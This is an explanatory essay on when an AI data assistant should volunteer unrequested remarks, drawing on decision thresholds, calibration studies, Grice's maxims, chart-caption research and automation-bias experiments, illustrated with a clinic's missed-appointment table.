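*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking a question gains no useful information unless the answer could change what the assistant believes or does next. The same is true of checking data. If the clinic's table has no site column, checking it can't reveal that bookings moved from one site to the other, so offering to check wastes the manager's time. The assistant would do better to ask the manager whether anything else changed in April.

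If the table does have a site column, the assistant can compare the sites itself instead of asking anyone. It will find that neither improved and can drop the explanation. The comparison takes some computing time but doesn't take up the manager's time.

*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea in a system that decides when to offer unrequested help with coding, writing and everyday tasks. The system reasons for longer only when its first estimate is within 0.1 of the threshold, which happened in about 11% of cases. A panel of three AI judges rated 79% of its offers appropriate with this approach, compared with 71% when it never reasoned for longer and 75% when it always did.

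### Where the probabilities come from

The rule works only if the assistant's probabilities are calibrated. For example, about 90% of the remarks it rates at 0.9 should be right. If it overstates every probability by 0.2, it will state the reminder explanation outright once the true probability reaches 0.7, even though telling is then worth 0.5 and asking is worth 2.5.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied a closely related decision, in which a model makes a prediction and then either acts on it or hands the case to a person. They prove that it should hand over whenever its chance of being right is below

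$$1 - \frac{\text{cost of handing over}}{\text{cost of an error}}$$

With costs of 1 and 10, this is 0.9, which matches the boundary between asking and telling in the table. They also prove that the expected cost rises as the probabilities become more biased in either direction.

They then tested eight models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 comparisons. GPT-5 Mini looked well calibrated on average, estimating its accuracy at 80% when it was 78%, but its estimates for individual groups of cases ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. The models differed greatly in how sure they had to be before acting. One acted more often than not once its accuracy passed 53%, while two would, by the researchers' estimate, have handed over most cases even with perfect accuracy.

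Part of this is easy to fix. When the researchers told GPT-5 Mini that an error was four times as bad as handing over, and let it reason for longer, it chose the option with the lower expected loss in 87% of cases, up from 65%. They also trained a smaller model to do the calculation explicitly, and it was almost perfect as long as the prompt included how likely its prediction was to be right. Without that figure, it made one up and chose correctly about 84% of the time. So a model can learn the rule, but it needs a reliable probability to apply it.

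The numbers models give for their own confidence are unreliable. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model facing uncertain cases wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words and 80% of the time when it gave a numerical rating. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%. An assistant whose confidence always fell in that range would never stay silent about the reminders, because silence requires a probability below 0.2. The same paper cites an argument that marking answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing. Developers can counter this with scoring rules that build the threshold into training.

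When the probability estimates are poor, the formula can do worse than a flat cutoff. Fu and colleagues tested several rules on a model they had not yet trained to estimate probabilities. With a flat cutoff of 0.5, the model offered help in 92% of the cases that called for it, and 28% of its offers were false alarms. With a threshold calculated from fixed penalties, it offered help in only 39% of those cases, and 40% of its offers were false alarms. After training, the full system, which adjusts its threshold to the user's estimated need, did better than the untrained model with the flat cutoff, though training may have improved more than the probability estimates.

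An assistant also has trouble learning from its mistakes because, as Tang and colleagues point out, it sees users reject its bad suggestions but doesn't find out whether they needed help when it stayed silent. The manager may complain about a false alarm, but can't complain about a repeated week that neither of them noticed. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) also warns that calibration can transfer poorly to specialized subjects, so an assistant that is well calibrated on general knowledge may not be on clinic bookings.

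### When an offer plants the idea

In the table above, the only harm from asking about a wrong explanation is the manager's lost time. But the question "Would you like me to check whether the reminders caused the April fall?" may also leave the manager thinking that the reminders probably did cause it, especially if the manager is too busy to accept the offer.

In *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (Swann, Giuliano and Wegner, 1982), male students formed an impression of a woman from a recorded interview. Some heard only the interviewer's questions. Those who heard questions like "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" rated her 5.0 on a seven-point scale of extroversion. Those who heard questions about feeling left out rated her 3.8, and students who heard no interview rated her 4.4. The students could tell the questions were leading, but still assumed the interviewer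 had grounds for asking them. In a second experiment, the researchers said the questions were drawn at random from a fishbowl, and the effect disappeared.

A chatbot can have a similar effect on memory. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), when a chatbot asked people misleading questions about a robbery, they formed nearly three times as many false memories as a control group. That chatbot kept pressing the false suggestion when people were unsure, so an ordinary offer should do less damage.

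Even a modest effect would change the calculation, though. Suppose that when the reminders are not the cause, one offer in five still leads the manager to believe they are. The expected utility of asking then falls from 5p − 1 to 7p − 3, and asking is best only when p is between about 0.43 and 0.88, instead of between 0.2 and 0.9.

The assistant can reduce the risk by offering to look at what changed in April, without naming a cause. If it does name the reminders, it can add that it is asking about them only because they began in the same month. This might work as the fishbowl did, by showing the manager how little evidence is behind the question.

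### Several remarks, different managers

The formula values each remark separately, but one remark can reduce the value of another. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure about the repeated week, so the warning is worth about 19, and mentioning the April pattern would be worth 1 by itself. If the longer reply makes the manager 10% less likely to take in the warning, adding the pattern gains 1 but loses 1.9. Remarks can also overlap. A manager who has already noticed the April fall gains little from hearing about it.

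Tang and colleagues suggest giving an assistant an overall budget for interruptions and questions. One way to apply a budget is to count a fixed penalty $k$ against every remark for the attention it takes, whether or not it is right. The threshold then becomes $(H + k)/(H + B)$. With $k = 1$, it rises from 0.05 to 0.10 for the repeated week and from 0.67 to 0.73 for the reminders. Tabalba, Lee and colleagues (2024) address overlap more directly in *ArticulatePro*. Their assistant listens to people exploring climate data, draws charts unasked, and keeps a record of what it has already shown so that it doesn't repeat itself.

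Managers also differ in what they want. A volunteered remark helps only if it is true and the manager has a use for it. Here $p$ is the probability that the remark is true, whereas Horvitz's probability was about the user's goal. If the manager has a use for the explanation with probability $n$, the expected benefit is $nB$ and the threshold becomes $H/(H + nB)$. Fu and colleagues use a formula of this form. For the reminders, the threshold is 0.67 if the manager certainly wants an explanation, 0.8 if the chance is one in two, and 0.95 if it is one in ten.

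An assistant therefore has two kinds of uncertainty, which call for different questions. It can ask "Shall I check what else changed in April?" when it is unsure about the facts, and "What do you need this for?" when it is unsure about the manager's purpose. *Vision* (2026) similarly proposes that assistants should respond differently depending on what they are unsure about and whether further interaction is likely to resolve it.

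The user's expertise also matters. A manager who has run the clinic for years may already know that bookings moved to site B. A wrong explanation would do this manager little harm, say 2, and a right one little good, say 1. The threshold for telling is still 0.67 because the ratio of harm to benefit hasn't changed, but an offer to explain that has a downside of 1 is never worth making.

LookOut let users set the utilities or the thresholds, and Khan and colleagues' SpotMe lets users limit how much initiative it takes. Even for one user, the harm of a wrong choice varies. Horvitz notes that an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, and that failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it.

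### What the manager infers from silence

Counting silence as zero assumes that a manager who hears nothing learns nothing. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explains why people do learn from what a speaker leaves out. He argues that conversation is normally cooperative and that speakers are expected to follow certain maxims. Three of them matter here:

- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more.
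- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.

Hearers assume that the speaker is following these maxims and work out what the speaker must believe if so. If a stranded driver says "I am out of petrol" and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner, the driver concludes that the garage may well be open, because otherwise the reply would be irrelevant. Hearers also draw conclusions from what is left out. In another of Grice's examples, a teacher recommends a pupil for a philosophy job by praising his English and his attendance. The teacher must know how good the pupil is at philosophy and that the reader wants to hear about it, so the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at it.

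Similarly, a manager who reads only "March, with 214" will conclude that no week is repeated. That would be a sensible conclusion if a careful colleague had given the answer, but it is wrong if the assistant missed the repetition.

The more often the assistant catches faults, the more its silence should reassure the manager. Suppose one table in ten has a serious fault and the assistant never raises a false alarm. If it catches 95% of faults, a table it stays silent about has about a 0.6% chance of a serious fault. If it catches only half, the chance is about 5%. A manager who mistakes the second assistant for the first will underestimate the risk almost tenfold, and each correct warning makes this mistake easier to make.

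Horvitz's rule can account for this because it gives silence one utility when the remark would have been right and another when it would have been wrong. Suppose silence about a real fault discourages further checks and so leaves the manager 10 worse off. The warning is then worth 30 rather than 20, and the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.03. Grice also observes that a speaker can cancel an implication. The assistant can say "I counted the rows but didn't check them for errors" so that the manager doesn't take its silence to mean there are none, though it would usually be better to check.

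Extra information can also mislead, because readers look for the reason it was included. Suppose the assistant writes, "The missed rate fell in April. The clinic began sending text reminders in April." Both sentences are true, so each would easily pass the threshold, but the manager will assume they are related and conclude that the reminders worked. The assistant therefore has to apply the rule to the manager's likely conclusion as well as to the words.

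Sometimes a speaker doesn't have enough evidence to be as informative as the hearer would like. In Grice's example, someone asked where a friend lives replies "Somewhere in the South of France", and the hearer can infer that the speaker doesn't know the town. Similarly, LookOut displayed the whole week when it couldn't work out the day of a meeting. The clinic's assistant could say that the missed rate has been lower since April and that the table doesn't show why, which is less informative than an explanation but much more likely to be right.

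### What the rule leaves to judgment

The rule explains why an assistant that is equally sure of two remarks should sometimes make only one of them. It also narrows disagreements, because two people who apply the rule and still disagree about whether the assistant should speak must disagree about the probability, the harm or the benefit.

The threshold depends on whose harm the assistant counts, which the formula doesn't specify. Suppose the assistant suspects that a colleague's chart leaves out inconvenient months. If a false warning does the manager 1 unit of harm and a true one does 8 units of good, warning the manager is justified when the probability that the suspicion is right exceeds 1/9, or 0.11. But a false accusation could also damage the colleague's reputation. If the assistant counts that as 15 more units of harm, the threshold rises to 16/24, or 0.67.

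Some decisions may need fixed rules rather than a weighing of pros and cons. Fu and colleagues recommend hard safety constraints so that a system doing this weighing can't suppress a critical security warning. A clinic could similarly require the assistant to mention any sign that a patient is in danger, however unlikely the danger seems and however busy the manager is.

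## How words beside a chart change what people see in it

When the assistant volunteers a remark, the manager reads it alongside the table or chart and forms an impression from both. Most of the evidence on this comes from studies of charts with human-written titles, captions and annotations. In these studies, the words often influenced which feature of a chart readers came away with, and most readers saw no bias in the text. The words had much less effect on readers' opinions and predictions.

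### What people misread on their own

A bar chart of averages can mislead even when it is accurate. Suppose a bar shows that patients who missed appointments in January had an average age of 45. The ages 35 and 55 are equally far from the top of the bar, and the chart gives no reason to think either is more common. Newman and Scholl (2012), in *Bar Graphs Depicting Averages are Perceptually Misinterpreted*, found that people still judge the value inside the bar, in this case 35, to be more likely. They called this the within-the-bar bias and traced it to the way a bar fills the space on only one side of the average. Okan, Garcia-Retamero and Cokely (2018), in *Biasing and debiasing health decisions with bar graphs*, describe the bias as robust and warn that it can lead to systematic errors in decisions.

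Researchers disagree about whether people make a related error. Kerns and Wilmer reported in 2021 that people take the top of the bar as the upper limit of the data, as if the chart showed a count. Someone who does this would think that no patient was older than 45. In *Perception of means in bar charts*, Reimann found the within-the-bar bias but not this error. An assistant can guard against both by adding one sentence about the spread, such as "half of these patients were between 31 and 60". It could also plot a dot for each patient, as critics of bar charts have urged for decades.

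People also read causes into charts that show only that two things are correlated. In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019) generated 100 pairs of numbers with a correlation of 0.6. They presented the data in four forms and labelled it in four ways, for example as breakfasts and students' grades, smoking and lung cancer, or use of Internet Explorer and homicides. Each of 136 participants saw every form and every label once. The participants wrote what they concluded, then rated their agreement with a causal statement, such as that students would get better grades if they ate breakfast more often.

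| Form | Average agreement with the causal statement (0 to 100) | Drew a causal conclusion in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart with two bars | 77 | 34% |
| Written comparison of two groups | 71 | 39% |
| Line chart | 68 | 18% |
| Scatter plot | 67 | 21% |

Some of this agreement was justified, because smoking does cause lung cancer. The form had a small effect on the ratings, explaining about 3% of the variation that other factors left over. The plausibility of the causal claim explained about 27%.

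A second experiment, with 129 people, replaced the variable names with X and Y. Agreement with the causal statement averaged 85 when the chart sorted the data into two groups, 83 with eight and 64 with sixteen. This was a large effect, but people also saw a clearer correlation in the charts with fewer groups, probably because averaging over large groups hides the scatter. That may be part of why they agreed more with the causal statement.

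"18% in January to March, 14% from April" is a written comparison of two groups, the form that most often led people to a causal conclusion in their own words. The assistant could give each month's rate instead, but this probably wouldn't be enough. As *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024) points out, people saw causes in every type of chart that Xiong and colleagues tested, so avoiding certain types won't solve the problem. Adding a chart can make the problem worse. *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems* (2020) found that question-answering systems could create an illusion of causality by showing a scatter plot.

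A volunteered correction could help here, but just saying "correlation is not causation" may not. Some participants in the study by Xiong and colleagues knew this principle and used it to deny any correlation, although the chart plainly showed one. Those who avoided the causal conclusion had usually thought of another explanation, for example that organised students both get up in time for breakfast and get good grades. This suggests the assistant should name the rival explanation if it has one, such as "bookings also moved from site A to site B in April". Even that doesn't always work, because people can fit a third factor into a causal story. One participant suggested that using Internet Explorer makes people angry, and that anger leads to homicides.

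### The feature that the caption names

According to Zacks and Franconeri (2020), comparing values within a dataset is slow, and attention and previous experience guide the process. A chart of 12 months allows 66 comparisons between pairs of months, and no reader makes them all. A sentence beside the chart directs the reader's attention to a particular comparison.

Kim, Setlur and Agrawala (2021), in *Towards Understanding How Readers Integrate Charts and Captions*, tested how captions affect what people remember from line charts, using 43 charts. First, 219 people marked the most noticeable features of each chart. Another 2,168 people then each saw one chart, with one of nine captions or none, and wrote down its main points from memory. When a caption named the second or third most noticeable feature, or one that hardly stood out, people were more likely to mention it. Naming the most noticeable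 feature made less difference, probably because people mentioned it anyway. A caption that only described the axes had no detectable effect.

When a caption described a minor feature of a chart, people still reported the chart's most noticeable feature more often than the one in the caption. In one example, the chart shows mortgage rates peaking at 18.45% in 1981, while the caption mentions a slight rise from 1997 to 1999.

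When a caption draws readers to one feature, they mention others less. In *How Do Captions Affect Visualization Reading?*, Zhu, Cheng and Wu (2022) showed 101 people four line charts each, two with a single line and two with several. On the multi-line charts, many people mentioned features other than the two most noticeable ones when there was no caption, but significantly fewer did when a caption described one of those two. On the single-line charts, people mentioned the most noticeable feature less often when the caption described the second most noticeable one.

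Suppose an assistant shows a clinic manager a chart with three lines: the missed rate at site A, which stays at 20%; the rate at site B, which stays at 10%; and the total, which falls from 18% to 14%. The assistant adds, "The overall missed rate fell in April." The remark is true, but it could easily mislead the manager because it draws attention to the falling line and away from the two flat ones, which show that neither site improved. If the assistant mentions the fall, it should mention the flat lines in the same sentence.

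The wording of a caption also affected what people mentioned. Zhu and colleagues wrote some captions as statistics, such as the lowest and highest yearly change in Taiwan's exports, and others as descriptions of a shape, such as a dramatic drop and a rebound. When a chart had a single line, more people mentioned its main feature after a statistical caption. When it had several lines, more people mentioned each feature after a description of shape. These comparisons used only four charts and about 40 takeaways for each bar in the results graph, so they are weak support for a general rule about how assistants should write.

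These results have two possible explanations. A caption may direct readers' attention to a feature, which they then look at and remember, or readers may simply remember the caption. Copying can't fully explain the results, because Zhu and colleagues excluded anyone who had copied a caption, and if people only repeated what they had read, a caption about a minor feature should have worked as well as one about a peak. But neither study asked people about the features they hadn't mentioned, so some readers may have noticed the other lines and thought them less important.

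### Titles that take a side

A chart's title can be true and still give only half of what the chart shows. *Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics* (Kong, Liu and Karahalios, 2018) used two charts that each supported two opposite messages. One showed that the United States had accepted more Syrian refugees than most of the other countries on the chart, but the fewest relative to its population. The other showed the US military budget falling as a share of the economy but rising in constant dollars. For each chart, the researchers chose a title someone had written in an earlier survey and wrote a matching one for the other side. One title in each pair favoured a policy, such as admitting more refugees, and the other opposed it. The researchers showed 104 people both charts, each chart under one of its two titles, and later asked them for the main message.

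When the title favoured the policy, 46% of the recalled messages favoured it and 12% opposed it. When the title opposed the policy, 13% favoured it and 29% opposed it. The rest, about half of all the messages, were neutral. Two true titles led readers to different conclusions from the same data. Nobody saw the charts without a title, so the experiment can't show what people would have recalled on their own.

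Few readers noticed the slant. About 80% called the information neutral, whether or not the title agreed with their own opinion, as did 89% of people with no opinion on the topic. Many explained that the chart just presented statistics. When asked to recall the titles, 43 of the 104 had forgotten at least one, though many of them had already given that title's message as the main message of the chart. One reproduced a title's message exactly, then wrote that "the title was not important enough to save to memory".

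The clinic's data would support two titles of this kind, "Missed rate falls by more than a fifth" and "Patients still miss one appointment in seven". An assistant that volunteers only one has taken a side, perhaps unintentionally, and the manager will probably read that title as plain fact.

A follow-up study, *Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment* (Kong, Liu and Karahalios, 2019), made the mismatch between title and chart more obvious. One group of 100 people saw a chart that highlighted the opposite side from the title, and another 100 saw a chart that left out the data the title referred to.

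| What the recalled message matched | Chart highlighted the other side | Chart left out the title's side |
|---|---|---|
| General topic only | 53% | 47% |
| Title | 34% | 32% |
| Chart | 14% | 21% |

The messages people recalled still matched the title more often than the chart, although about half gave only the general topic. The effect came mostly from the refugee chart. For the military budget chart, 23% of people recalled a decrease after a title announcing one, and 20% did after a title announcing an increase. Between 72% and 87% of people called the information neutral. Readers became somewhat more suspicious when the chart left out the side the title described, but 60% of the responses still rated the title as appropriate.

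This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that readers rely more on the chart than on the caption when the caption names a minor feature. A likely reason for the difference is that their line charts had obvious peaks and slopes, whereas the refugee chart required readers to compare several bars or add them up. If so, words influence readers most when no pattern in the chart stands out.

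### Why explanations stick

Captions influence readers more when they add outside context than when they only describe the data. Kim and colleagues wrote each caption with and without such context, such as the claim that mortgage rates peaked because of runaway inflation. Adding it made people more likely to mention the feature that the caption described. For 27 of the 43 charts, the researchers invented the data and used Wikipedia to make up plausible context, so those explanations could not have been the real causes.

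Stokes, Setlur and colleagues (2022), in *Striking a Balance*, compared all four levels of content. They showed 302 people line charts with annotations at different levels and collected 736 takeaways, a third of which repeated an annotation in the same or similar words. The influence of an annotation depended heavily on its level:

- A statistic made people about 1.6 to 2 times as likely to report a statistic as other annotations did.
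- A trend made people no more likely to report a trend than a statistic or a basic label did. Most takeaways were about trends anyway.
- Outside context made people about six times as likely to report outside context as a statistic or a basic label did.

People rarely came up with outside context themselves. Of the 110 takeaways that included it, 88 repeated an annotation that supplied it. People were also less than half as likely to report a trend after reading an annotation with outside context as after reading one about a trend. Part of this difference is due to the scoring, because the researchers counted a takeaway that included both as outside context.

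The manager can probably see the April fall without help, so pointing it out may not change much. But the manager might never have thought of the reminders as the cause, and once the assistant suggests them, they may well become the main thing the manager remembers. The remark with the weakest support in the data is therefore likely to have the most influence. Readers don't seem to notice this influence, since Stokes and colleagues found that people did not report relying more on the text when it gave outside context.

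Position also had some influence. Readers were more likely to repeat text that was close to the data, although Stokes and colleagues had expected titles to have the most effect. Readers may therefore be more likely to repeat an explanation that the assistant writes on the chart than the same sentence in its reply.

### Opinions and predictions change less

In the 2018 study by Kong and colleagues, the slant of the chart titles did not significantly affect people's attitudes to refugees or military spending. Most people gave the same opinion before and after, which is not surprising since they already had firm views on these topics.

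Predictions are a better test for a business chart, and here too words had little effect. In *The Role of Text in Visualizations*, Stokes, Bearfield and Hearst gave 640 people an ambiguous chart of a contest in which Blue was always ahead but Green was catching up. Some of the charts had a title or annotation that supported one side. Predictions agreed with the text 57% of the time on bar charts and 51% on line charts, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the text had no influence. Text that added outside context influenced predictions no more than other kinds of text, and a second experiment with openly biased wording also found only small effects.

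The text had a much clearer effect on people's opinion of the chart's author. When asked which side the author favoured, 68% of those who saw bar charts and 62% of those who saw line charts picked the side the text supported. The study in which readers of slanted titles called the information neutral asked a different question. People may be able to guess which way an author leans when they have to choose, yet not think of the chart as biased when asked how neutral its information is. The contest was also fictional, so nobody had a reason to trust the chart's source.

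People whose prediction contradicted the text rated its author as more biased. Similarly, a manager who already doubts that the reminders worked may be quick to suspect an assistant that praises them, while one who hoped they would work has less reason to check.

### When the reader passes the chart on

Once people know about a pattern, they find it hard to imagine not seeing it. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. In one demonstration, people tapped out the rhythm of familiar songs and estimated that listeners would recognise about 50% of them, but the listeners recognised about 3%.

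*The Curse of Knowledge in Visual Data Communication* (Xiong, van Weelden and Franconeri, 2019) found the same problem with charts. In the first experiment, 18 students read a story about an election and then looked at a chart of polling data for four parties. Each of the story's three versions explained the rises and falls of a different pair of parties. The students then predicted what people who hadn't read the story would notice first. They tended to pick the features their version had described, even though the researchers had told them to ignore the story. Only six students read each version, but the researchers found the effect across four experiments, including one with a different type of chart. They also report that annotations on the chart can make the effect stronger.

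A volunteered remark could have a similar effect on the manager, who might then forward the chart to head office without the remark. Xiong and colleagues note that people generally leave out information they assume others already have. The omission is harmless if the remark was about the April fall. But if the assistant warned that March includes a repeated week, the manager may now see an obviously inflated bar, while head office sees only that March was the worst month. The assistant can prevent this by correcting the chart or putting the warning on it.

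### When an AI writes the words

In all these studies of what readers take away from a chart, people wrote the text, and the readers had not asked a question. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested the effect of an AI's unrequested remark by giving people the same data and the same requested answer with and without it. *Combining Text and Visuals for Effective Data Communication* (Stokes, 2025) still describes the role of text in charts as understudied, even when people write the text.

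The closest recent study, *Understanding How Paper Writers Use AI-Generated Captions in Figure Caption Writing* (2025), is about writers. It gave 18 researchers AI-written captions for figures from their own papers and asked them to rewrite the original captions. Most began by copying large parts of the AI text and then refined it, even though they knew the figures well. If the manager does the same with the assistant's reply, the assistant's remarks will reach head office under the manager's name, and nobody there will know they came from an answer to a question about one month.

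The effect on the manager could be weaker than in the caption studies because the manager has a specific question. Stokes and colleagues cite earlier work in which even exaggerated titles did not change people's answers to specific questions about a chart, although readers paid less attention to the axes. But the effect could also be stronger, because the manager uploaded a table. A table has no peak or steep line to draw attention away from the assistant's words, and the manager may not look at the rows at all.

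## Why people accept a conclusion they did not ask for

A manager who reads the assistant's reply without looking at the rows relies on the assistant to check them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, and it leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the machine, as when the manager pays for more reminders because the assistant wrongly credited them with the April fall. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not mention it. Suppose the assistant pointed out faults in the last five tables but overlooks the repeated week in this one. The manager assumes this table has no faults and prepares for a busy March.

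### Both errors in a flight simulator

In the best-known experiment, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), 80 students flew a basic flight simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Half had a computer that prompted them when something needed doing, and half had instruments alone. The researchers told the students that the instruments were always right and that the computer was highly reliable but not infallible. When the computer gave a false prompt that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. When the computer gave no prompt for an event that the instruments showed, students missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the computer.

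*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, reports that each student had 100 events to respond to, and that the computer was silent about six of them and wrong about another six. The computer caused errors that hardly ever happened without it, but students who had it still did better overall. They responded correctly to 89 events on average, compared with 84 for the others, because the computer's correct prompts helped with the remaining 88.

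The students didn't trust the computer blindly, since on average they guessed that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Pilots also acted differently from what they said they believed. In a simulated flight, nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators would show a real fire. Afterwards the same pilots said that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. A manager who says "I always check what the AI tells me" may also sincerely believe it and be wrong.

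Researchers have since studied automation bias widely in medicine. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a systematic review by Goddard and colleagues (2012), mainly of systems that advise doctors. They examined how often the bias occurs, what makes it worse and what reduces it, and concluded that relying too much on such advice can lead people to adopt wrong judgments. The same paper cites Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), who attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention. On that account, managers are most at risk when they are busy with other tasks.

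### Experience helps, but not enough

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and showed them a suggested rating for each, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

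| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The effect may differ in size in practice, since the researchers invented the suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong. But the opening run of correct suggestions is realistic. A manager who has had ten good answers in a row from an assistant is in much the same position as these radiologists at the eleventh mammogram.

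Experience gave more protection in a smaller experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI markings. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 with or without the AI. But thirty readings are too few to show that false markings don't affect very experienced readers.

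It isn't clear which kind of experience would protect the clinic manager from accepting a wrong conclusion. Someone who has run a clinic for 20 years might immediately reject a wrong claim about staffing but have little practice in judging whether the assistant has correctly explained why a rate fell.

### Trials with language models

Training in how to use AI does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored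 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone, then answer again after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer.

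Other studies report much lower rates of harm, partly because they calculate the rate over all cases, including those where the AI was right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports harm from adopting wrong AI output in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so its wrong output led to harm 10% of the time.

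The total harm depends on how often the advice is wrong and how often people follow it when it is wrong. In most of these experiments, people followed wrong advice uncomfortably often. The main protection in the lung trial was the AI's 98% accuracy. An assistant that volunteers causes for patterns in tables is unlikely to be right that often, because the table frequently doesn't contain the cause.

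### When the assistant says nothing

Few of the recent trials measure omission errors, but there are signs that these errors persist. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. When an assistant that usually warns of faults gives no warning, it is giving much the same advice.

Whether such an assistant reduces the number of missed faults depends on how careful the manager would be without it. Let $m_0$ be the share of faults that the manager misses when working alone, $m_1$ the share missed when the assistant is present but silent, and $c$ the share of faults that the assistant catches. If the manager acts on every warning, the share missed with the assistant is $(1-c)\,m_1$. This is lower than $m_0$ when

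$$c > 1 - \frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

The students in the flight simulator missed 3% of events when working alone and 41% when the computer was silent. A manager with those rates would need an assistant that catches more than 93% of faults to do better than working alone. With one that catches only half, the manager would miss about 20% of faults instead of 3%. A manager who would miss 60% of faults alone and 90% with a silent assistant would do better with an assistant that catches more than a third of faults, even though it makes the manager less careful.

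Most people who upload a table to ask for a single number are probably closer to the second manager, so warnings are usually worth giving. But an assistant that checks only some things could do the most harm to users who would otherwise check everything themselves.

### What makes a remark convincing

To follow only correct advice, people must be able to tell which advice is correct, and an assistant's writing gives them poor clues. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers and explanations from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

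The researchers also measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. The score is the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. People reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability, most of which never reached the reader.

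A second set of experiments varied the length of the explanations and the confidence they expressed. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People had more confidence in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Stated confidence also had a strong effect. People rated answers that began "I am sure" highest, followed by "I am somewhat sure" and then "I am not sure".

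Suppose the assistant follows its claim about the reminders with three sentences on why text messages help patients remember. The manager will probably become more confident in the claim, although none of those sentences is evidence about this clinic. Many assistants habitually write such sentences, and training tends to encourage the habit.

Citations can mislead in a similar way. Chanda and colleagues had the doctors judge whether each source supported the AI's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases if at least one source seemed to support the AI, and in 2 of 25 cases otherwise. The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain some of this difference. Still, the same thing could happen at the clinic if an assistant cited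 the clinic's records to show that reminders began in April. The citation would accurately support the date, but a busy manager could easily take it as evidence of the cause.

A label can also change a judgment. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave veterinary radiologists an AI's confidence that each of 33 findings was present in an X-ray, and added a red flag whenever that confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings that the AI rated at 55% to 59%, and 48% of those it rated at 60% to 65%. The AI's confidence was nearly the same in both groups, so the flag probably caused much of the difference. An assistant that puts "Key insight:" in bold before a remark may have a similar effect.

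Explanations don't reliably help people spot mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. People also defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Checking the cause of the April fall could take an afternoon and require data from outside the table, which gives the manager another reason to accept the assistant's explanation.

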